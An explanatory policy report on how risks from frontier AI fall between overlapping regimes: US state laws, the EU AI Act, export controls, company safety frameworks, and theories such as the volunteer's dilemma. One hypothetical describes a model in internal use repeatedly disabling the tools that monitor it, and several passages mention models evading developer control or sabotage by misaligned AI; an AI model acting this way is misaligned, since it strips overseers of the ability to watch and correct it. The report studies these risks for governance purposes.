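# Risks that fall between overlapping safety rules for frontier AI

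## The rules that apply to frontier AI and what triggers each

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and sell access to them for uses such as programming, research and office work. Some of the same abilities can help a person break into a computer network or work towards a biological weapon, and a model that acts with little supervision may cause unintended damage.

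No single law covers all of these risks. Instead, several regimes apply, each a set of rules with its own purpose, trigger and enforcer. A few, all recent, address frontier models directly. The others serve different purposes. Export controls keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, cybersecurity rules protect networks, makers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, and sectors such as medicine and banking have their own laws. A dangerous use of a model can be relevant to several regimes without triggering any of them.

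### Compute, weights and other basic terms

The first test in most of the frontier laws is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Engineers count the total operations in FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the US state laws, and about 12 days to reach 10^25, the main threshold in the European Union. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The drawback is that compute measures the effort put into a model rather than its capability, and better methods get more capability from the same compute.

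Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and once someone has downloaded such an open-weight model, the developer cannot take it back. Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer remote access, so customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The provider can then watch for misuse and close accounts.

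Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data and at a small fraction of the original cost. A downstream modifier is a firm that fine-tunes another developer's model and uses or supplies the result. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools with little human direction, for example running programs, sending messages or buying services.

### From company policy to state law

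The oldest rules made specifically for frontier models are company policies. In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards follow if a model has them. Under a typical commitment, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company will tighten security around the weights and block such requests before release. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which promise such frameworks. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, places them among the lightest of the nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes it compares. Each company chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results, and can rewrite its framework on its own.

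State legislatures have since turned the practice into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The Act's text, available in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two categories of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

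All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents, roughly the gravest harms and losses of control, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the Office summaries of the risk from internal deployment, meaning their own use of their models. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a model above the compute line must therefore report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

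The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Fifty unconnected frauds of $100 million each would fall outside the definition, despite totaling $5 billion, because none exceeds $1 billion on its own.

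SB 53 is mostly a law about information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as aiming to produce evidence for later policy by having companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The Act therefore does not require a licence or create a power to stop a release.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the official code, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk, but gives developers 72 hours to report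 an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make further rules, and large developers will fund it. Penalties apply only to large developers and rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Act's main novelty, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also singles out, is that a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance. Under the engrossed bill, a version from before the signing (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), this duty and the duty to have a framework both start on 1 January 2028. The engrossed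 bill also makes the audit annual, bars any financial interest between the developer and the auditor, and requires the developer to publish the auditor's report with redactions.

The three states use the same pair of thresholds, so all three enforce their laws against the same companies. A model below 10^26 operations falls outside all three laws. The number of models above that line is uncertain. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put three models above it (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count probably misses newer models, because the three models all date from 2025 and outside estimates depend on what developers disclose.

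People disputed whether compute was the right threshold before any of these laws passed. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, he objected, among other things, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the most expensive ones. SB 53 still uses a compute threshold, although the Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

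No federal statute imposes similar requirements. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to models before release. Around the same time, two members of Congress published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also uses the 10^26 threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft drops the condition that the harm arise from a single incident. The draft would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This preemption, or displacement of state law by federal law, would affect the three state acts most.

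### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to smaller models than the three US state laws do. According to CSIS, the Act's duties for general-purpose models start at 10^23 operations. From that point, the provider (whoever places the model on the market) must keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. At 10^25, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can designate a model below 10^25 as subject to the same duties. None of the state laws gives an agency that power. The EU thresholds also apply regardless of the provider's revenue. The Act covers a wider range of risks as well. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental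 rights alongside cybersecurity and loss of human control.

The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. A company that signs the Code accepts specific measures, including outside evaluation of its most capable models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that they do.

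Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new enforcement powers article by article. The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures, require a provider to take a model off the market, and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

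The Office has started using its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Its capacity is weaker, with 36 people in the evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030.

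The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus package, which postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems. These duties concern particular uses of AI and will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. National authorities will do much of the enforcement on high-risk systems, but they are behind schedule. Member states had to notify the Commission of their central contact points by August 2025, and only eight had done so by March 2026.

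### Regimes written for other purposes

US export controls restrict the transfer of listed goods, software and technology abroad. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Department can also notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a stated item. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. The controls affect AI mainly by restricting advanced chips, but on 12 June 2026 the government also issued a directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. How far the law covers such remote access is a separate legal question.

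Cybersecurity rules apply to network operators and to people who break into networks. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires operators in sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing to manage security risks and report significant incidents. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. A model's ability to carry out an intrusion does not by itself trigger either law.

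In synthesis screening, makers of DNA and RNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Much of this screening is voluntary or a condition of public research money. Sector law applies based on how a product is used. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, regardless of how much compute went into it.

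| What is regulated | Who carries the duty | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks: dangerous capabilities of a developer's own models | The developer | Capability thresholds that the developer sets | The developer, unless a law requires compliance | Not by themselves |
| California SB 53: catastrophic risk from frontier models | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | More than 10^26 FLOP; for large developers, also revenue above $500 million | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
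| New York RAISE Act: the same risk | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same thresholds | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: the same risk | The same developers | The same thresholds | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
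| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties; 10^25 or designation for the full set | European AI Office | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice: detailed measures under the AI Act | Providers that sign | Signature | AI Office, through the Act | Voluntary |
| US export controls: listed goods, software and technology | Exporters | Item, destination, recipient or use; an "is informed" letter | Commerce Department | Yes |
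| Cybersecurity rules: networks and access to them | Network operators; anyone who seeks access | Operator's sector and size; an incident or intrusion | National authorities and prosecutors | Yes |
| Synthesis screening: orders for DNA and RNA | Makers and, under some funding terms, buyers | A suspect sequence or customer | Research funders and the industry | Varies; much is voluntary |
| Sector law: products and services such as medical devices and loans | Makers and licensed firms | Intended use or a licensed activity | Sector regulators | Statutes bind; guidance often does not |

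### How a risk escapes the rules

A gap is a risk that no regime covers in practice. It can arise in three ways, and the remedy differs for each.

Sometimes no rule applies. Suppose a model writes thousands of distinct, plausible objections to every building application in an American town, and the planning office stops functioning. Nobody has broken into a computer, exported anything or ordered DNA, and the harm falls far short of a state law's definition of catastrophe. Only a new rule or a wider definition would cover this case.

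In other cases, a rule addresses the risk, but the model falls below its threshold. For example, a company in California might train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and find that it can attack the software of a power grid as well as models trained with four times as much compute. SB 53 was written with such attacks in mind, but the company has no duties under it because the model used only half of the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

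A rule can also apply without anyone having both the duty and the power to act. For example, a large developer might tell California's Office of Emergency Services, in its regular summary, that a model in internal use keeps disabling the tools that monitor it. The Office can read the summary, but SB 53 gives it no authority to order a halt. If the developer's own framework allows continued use, the Attorney General has no violation to sue over. Similarly, for a year, providers of general-purpose models in the EU had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

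A related case is the stretched rule, which an authority uses to cover a risk it was not written for. For example, city officials who fear a model running in a local data centre might close the building under the fire code. This covers the risk for the moment, but the fire code's requirements have nothing to do with the model. The owner can reopen by fixing the wiring, a court may find that the officials misused the code, and the same model can run in another city, in a building that passes inspection.

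## Theories of why several regulators can leave a risk uncovered

Regulators' powers often overlap. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites a 2016 count by Farhang and Yaver, which found that the average US law delegates power to almost three executive agencies. Two agencies with power over the same risk may catch each other's mistakes, or each may leave the work to the other. Scholars have argued for both outcomes since the 1960s. Much of the disagreement is about regulators' incentives and whether regulators tend to miss the same things.

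### The regulatory commons

In 2003 the legal scholar William Buzbee used the term "regulatory commons" for a problem that several regulators could address but none is clearly in charge of, and which they therefore tend to leave alone. For example, if an open-weight model turned out to be good at finding flaws in the software that hospitals use to schedule operations, a medical regulator, a cybersecurity agency, a state attorney general and the European AI Office might each find some basis for looking into it, but none would clearly be in charge. The term alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each keeps the gain from an extra animal while all of them bear the damage. In Buzbee's theory, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and the problem is that it goes unused.

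Buzbee argues that officials get little credit for solving a problem that belongs to no one in particular, and that the public is unlikely to blame any one agency for a bad situation it did not create. An agency that steps in cannot control the others, whose actions may make its new rule ineffective. An official who spends staff time and political capital on the hospital software therefore risks failing in public, but would risk little by doing nothing. He also draws on behavioural economics to argue that a preference for the status quo is especially strong when the harm is dispersed and authority is fragmented.

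Many accounts of bureaucracy predict too much regulation rather than gaps, because officials want larger budgets and wider powers. Freeman and Rossi (2012) point out in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that agencies do defend their territory. But they can still leave risks uncovered, since an agency can fight to keep a power it seldom uses.

Frontier AI gives Buzbee's theory mixed support. California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws within about ten months, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to act. But those laws cover catastrophes, and a politician can claim credit for preventing one. The theory applies better to dispersed harms that no regulator is clearly responsible for, such as a long series of unconnected frauds.

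### Shared regulatory space

Freeman and Rossi call overlapping authority "shared regulatory space" and distinguish four arrangements within it. They avoid the word "redundancy" because it suggests that agencies duplicate each other's work, and the duplication is rarely exact.

Sometimes a legislature gives several agencies the same function. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, and the three state attorneys general will soon enforce nearly identical frontier laws. In other cases, each agency has its own product or territory within a larger task, as sector regulators do when firms they regulate start using general-purpose models. Agencies with different missions may also depend on each other. Much of the land along the US border belongs to agencies responsible for conservation, so the border police need their cooperation. Similarly, the theft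 of a model's weights could concern both export control officials and cybersecurity officials. Finally, several agencies may each have to approve an activity, such as building a power line across federal land, though none of the frontier laws requires this.

A gap is most likely when many agencies each handle part of a task and nobody is responsible for the whole. Freeman and Rossi give US financial regulation before 2010 as an example. Critics called it duplicative, but it also left some nonbank financial institutions without a regulator.

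Freeman and Rossi think merging the agencies, the obvious remedy, is rarely politically feasible. Congressional committees dislike giving up agencies they oversee, and divided authority lets members claim credit for popular decisions and blame someone else's agency for the rest. Freeman and Rossi therefore favour coordination through duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, and joint rules. A duty to consult is weak if the advice comes late. In one case they cite, the US ocean agency NOAA raised concerns about drilling in the Gulf of Mexico when the permitting agency had apparently already decided. Written agreements are flexible, but courts mostly cannot enforce them, and they work best where the agencies already get along.

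Coordination is also separate from overlap, as Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*. Two agencies can have the same powers without ever communicating, or plan everything together despite having entirely distinct powers. A reform that only redraws the boundaries between agencies may therefore not fix a failure to communicate.

### The regime complex

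Most of these remedies assume that the regulators have a common superior. Congress can order two federal agencies to consult, and the President can put pressure on both, but California and the European Commission have no common superior. Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) introduced the term "regime complex" for this situation in international law, meaning a set of partially overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with no agreed hierarchy among them.

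Their case was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them. Five sets of international arrangements applied, covering plant breeders' rights, food and agriculture, seed banks, trade and biodiversity. Different governments and ministries negotiated each one on its own timetable. Most of the rules distinguished "raw" material found in the wild from "worked" material that someone had improved and could therefore own. Seed varieties that farmers had improved over centuries fit neither category well, and many modern intellectual property rules did not recognise the farmers' work.

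Raustiala and Victor propose that regime complexes develop in four ways, and frontier AI already shows signs of some of them. First, they expect existing rules to shape later ones. New York, for example, adopted California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. Second, parties look for the forum that suits them best, so a developer that dislikes the state laws might press Congress to preempt them. Third, inconsistencies build up between regimes. California and New York's different deadlines for reporting an incident are a small example. Fourth, negotiators tend to write broad rules and leave the difficult questions to whoever applies them, much as the EU left the details of the AI Act's duties to the Code of Practice.

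Raustiala and Victor were mainly interested in conflicts between rules, which are easier to see than gaps. A company facing two contradictory duties will complain to both regulators, but when no duty applies, the people at risk may not know there is anything to complain about.

### Overlap as a safeguard

The classic defence of overlap is *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) by the political scientist Martin Landau. It opens with an emergency landing that Landau's plane made because of a rudder problem. The pilot later explained that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau attributed the airliner's reliability to its redundancy and applied the same reasoning to government, where reformers usually treated duplication as waste.

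*Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (Acquisition Talk, 2022) quotes a long passage in which Landau relies on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann. Enough unreliable parts, suitably arranged, can form a system as reliable as anyone wants, because the probability of failure falls exponentially as parts are added. A few extra agencies could therefore greatly improve safety at moderate cost. Overlap also helps people find errors, since an organisation working alone may have nothing to compare its results with.

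Acquisition Talk contrasts this with a process in which every step has to work. A hundred steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time all succeed only 36.6 percent of the time. A single regime has three such steps. Its rule has to cover the risk, the model has to meet the rule's threshold, and an official needs the power and the will to act. If each step works independently in 90 percent of cases, the regime still misses 27 percent. Landau argues that a second regime can catch much of what the first one misses.

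Landau's reasoning treats agencies rather like aircraft parts, which function the same whether or not there is a spare. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) drops that assumption. In Ting's model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and each agency has its own policy preferences and chooses its own effort. Extra agencies can help the principal when the agencies do not share its goals. They help less if even one agency largely agrees with the principal, and several agencies may then achieve less than one, because the agency that would have done the job alone has a reason to hold back when others might do it. Extra agencies may also be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency that neglects it.

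### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of free riding as a simple game. Suppose *n* identical regulators all know about the hospital software. If at least one acts, each of them gains a benefit *b*; otherwise none of them gains anything. Any regulator that acts also loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They all decide at the same moment, without knowing what the others will do.

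A lone regulator always acts, because *b* is larger than *c*. With *n* regulators, where *n* is at least two, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. In an equilibrium, no regulator can do better by changing its strategy alone. The only equilibrium in which all use the same strategy is for each to hold back with some probability *q*. Acting and holding back must then yield the same on average. Acting yields b − c. Holding back yields *b* unless all the others hold back too, for an average of b(1 − q^(n−1)). Setting the two equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all *n* hold back is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

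| Number of regulators | Chance that a given regulator acts, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% |

Adding regulators makes inaction more likely, though the chance levels off at c/b, the cost of acting divided by the benefit. The cost matters more than the number of regulators. With five regulators, cutting the cost from half of the benefit to a tenth reduces the chance of inaction from 42 to 6 percent, while removing three regulators instead reduces it only to 25 percent. Regulators gain nothing on average from free riding, since each ends up with b − c, the same as if it had acted every time.

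The result depends on the assumptions. Diekmann (1993) notes that the game also has *n* equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, but players usually cannot reach them without coordination. A law that names a lead agency supplies that coordination. If regulators can watch one another, they may wait to see who moves first. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyses what is lost through that delay. In some versions of the game, larger groups can be more likely to succeed if everyone who acts shares the work. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, finds that inaction still becomes more likely in larger groups when only one of the volunteers has to do the work, so duplicated effort does not fully explain the problem.

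The regulators Buzbee describes may be worse off than those in Diekmann's model. If the burden of acting outweighs the credit, no regulator acts, however many there are. And if other agencies can undo a regulator's work, it is no longer enough for one regulator to act.

### The layered-defence model

In a second model, which gives numbers for Landau's case, five regimes each examine every dangerous case and miss 30 percent of them. One catch is enough to prevent the harm, and no regime becomes less careful because the others exist. The chance that all five miss a given case is 0.3^5, or 0.24 percent, if their misses are independent, but it is 30 percent if they all miss the same cases, because four of the regimes then add no protection.

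A small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of having several regimes. Suppose that all five regimes fail together in 10 percent of cases for a common reason, such as a capability that nobody tests for, and that their remaining misses are independent. Each regime still misses 30 percent of cases overall, but together they now miss about 10 percent, roughly forty times as many as with full independence. A sixth regime with the same weakness would reduce that figure by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. Engineers know this problem well. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general rule that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance of a common-cause failure.

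Regulators fail independently in both models. The models differ mainly in that, in the volunteer's dilemma, each regulator makes less effort because it is counting on the others. With five regulators and c/b at 0.5, each fails to act 84 percent of the time. In the layered-defence model, five independent regimes would do worse than a single attentive one if the presence of the others raised each regime's miss rate from 30 percent to more than about 79 percent.

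Overlap between regulators remains worthwhile unless it causes a large loss of effort. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that extra guards at nuclear sites could reduce security, partly through shirking and shared errors. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments call for careful thought about numbers but do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same caution applies to arguments that adding regulators leaves risks uncovered.

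### What would show which model fits frontier AI

An investigator trying to show a volunteer's dilemma would need a case in which several authorities knew of the same risk, had the power to act, and held back. Internal records showing that each expected another to take the lead would be strong evidence, as would a change in behaviour after a law named one of them as responsible. Inaction alone is weak evidence, because an agency may have lacked the information or the legal power to act, or may have judged the risk small.

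To test the layered-defence model, a researcher could collect dangerous cases, record which regimes caught each one, and compare the share that all of them missed with the share expected if their misses were independent. Five regimes that each miss 30 percent of 1,000 cases would leave two or three uncaught if their misses were independent, and 300 if they all missed the same cases. The researcher would also have to decide whether a report counts as a catch when the office that receives it cannot order a halt.

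Some shared failures are already visible in the texts of the laws. The three state laws use the same compute threshold, so for any model below it they provide no more protection than one would. The EU regime is less likely to miss the same models, because its threshold is lower and the AI Office can designate smaller models. The regimes could also share a weakness in their evidence, since several rely heavily on developers' own tests and reports. If a developer's tests miss a capability, every authority that depends on them may miss it too.

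Neither model can show that a particular gap exists. The 30 percent miss rate is an illustration, and even a measured average would be little help in judging a specific risk, because a regime might catch every dangerous release by a large developer and none by a small one. If no rule covers a risk, every regime's miss rate for it is 100 percent, and adding more regimes of the same kind does not change that.

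## Studies that score the rules against lists of risks

Several research groups have looked for gaps by checking which policy documents address each item on a list of risks or good practices. The method can cover hundreds of documents and quickly shows which items none of them address. But coverage in these documents is only a rough guide to protection. A risk may have no AI-specific rule because an older law already covers it, and a detailed rule may protect nobody if no one enforces it.

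### Government documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document on each of 24 risks, giving 1 point for no mention, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for explicit governance measures, typically at least a paragraph. It scored coverage of 14 economic sectors in a similar way.

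Security, robustness and governance risks received the most attention. Environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, received little. For nearly every risk, fewer than half the documents that mentioned it scored 3. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which covers more than 950 documents, also puts multi-agent risks among the three least covered. The two results are not independent, because both studies used the AGORA archive and the same AI model.

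Hung and colleagues then compared coverage of each sector with the views of 272 experts, who had rated the sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. They converted the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. If experts rate hospitals' vulnerability to a risk at 4, which converts to 0.75, and 30 percent of the documents on that risk mention healthcare, the score is 0.45. The score would reach zero only if three-quarters of the documents on the risk mentioned healthcare, and no sector is likely to be mentioned that often. The scores are therefore useful for ranking sectors but cannot measure the size of a gap.

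Finance and healthcare received less attention than the experts' ratings would suggest. This is weak evidence of a gap, because AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, and both sectors have many such laws. Hung and colleagues warn that low coverage does not show inadequate governance. The sample also includes bills that never became law, so a risk with high coverage may still lack protection. The sample leaves out state law, including the California, New York and Illinois acts.

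The AI coder also makes mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, part of the same mapping project, warns that its results on "governance failure" are unusable because the model did not understand the category well enough. That category was among the most covered in CSET's findings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model tends to report coverage where there is none, which makes the high scores less reliable but the low ones somewhat more believable.

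A smaller comparison from 2026 scored 21 prominent instruments, including laws, international declarations and company frameworks, against 29 risk subcategories. Scores ranged from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement, and the average was 0.64. On alignment and control, the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 2.3 and the EU AI Act scored 1.3, but on economic and systemic risks the two companies' frameworks scored only 0.3 and 0. Companies write most about risks they can test for in their own models, and hardly at all about job losses or their own market power. The Act may have scored lower on alignment partly because it relies on the Code of Practice for detail. The scores also rest on one person's judgement.

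### Scores for company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, assesses twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers initially scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

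Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

The lowest scores were for having a process to find new kinds of risk, where no company scored above 10 percent and most scored zero. The median score for measures to show that a model will not escape control was 6 percent. Seven of the twelve frameworks got no credit for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

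These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, based on industries that have had decades to develop their practices. But the scoring is generous in another respect, because companies get credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality. A company could set its threshold for help with biological weapons so high that no model would ever reach it, and still get credit for having one.

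The studies also score companies' written commitments without checking whether the companies keep them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, released a month after the model, omitted the thresholds.

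Scorers can reach quite different results for the same company. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 percent to 20, while the rating project AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas AI Lab Watch also considers evidence such as safety research. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in their ranking.

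In the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The other five received a D or worse, and four of those (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had published no framework. The Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

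### Which risks the frameworks cover

The scores become outdated quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic published five newer versions between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta also revised their frameworks in April 2026. The table compares the latest versions that the Future of Life Institute lists as of June 2026, except for Anthropic, whose policy is the July version. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

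| Framework | Risks with a threshold | Risks left out, under study or without a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Cyberattacks; manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological weapons; long-range autonomy |
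| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | CBRN; cyberattacks; manipulation (exploratory); AI research and misalignment | None of the categories in the other rows that concern weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control | Manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons; physical autonomy |
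| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; loss of control | Cyberattacks |

All five have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. They differ most clearly on manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI had already removed its threshold for persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company deals with persuasion through other means, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

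The most surprising omission is that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't cover cyberattacks, even though the company's own Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. But Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for legal requirements, covers cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control, with two levels for each. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers much the same four areas. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must always consider these four risks, so the law has probably filled some of the gaps in the voluntary frameworks.

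Scoring only the better-known documents would therefore show gaps that the companies' other documents cover, at least on paper. Splitting commitments across documents also affects enforcement. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as the one it must follow under SB 53, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce. Anthropic's compliance framework mainly covers models it has released to customers and only some internal uses, so it may do less about harm a model causes before release.

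### How severe a harm has to be

Two frameworks can name the same risk but cover different cases. Anthropic's compliance framework includes harms of more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage, close to the definition in the state laws. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Google DeepMind gives no figure. If a model helped criminals cause $5 billion in damage to a power grid, the loss would exceed Anthropic's and xAI's figures but fall far below OpenAI's.

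Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" only for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company covers statutory definitions in its compliance documents.

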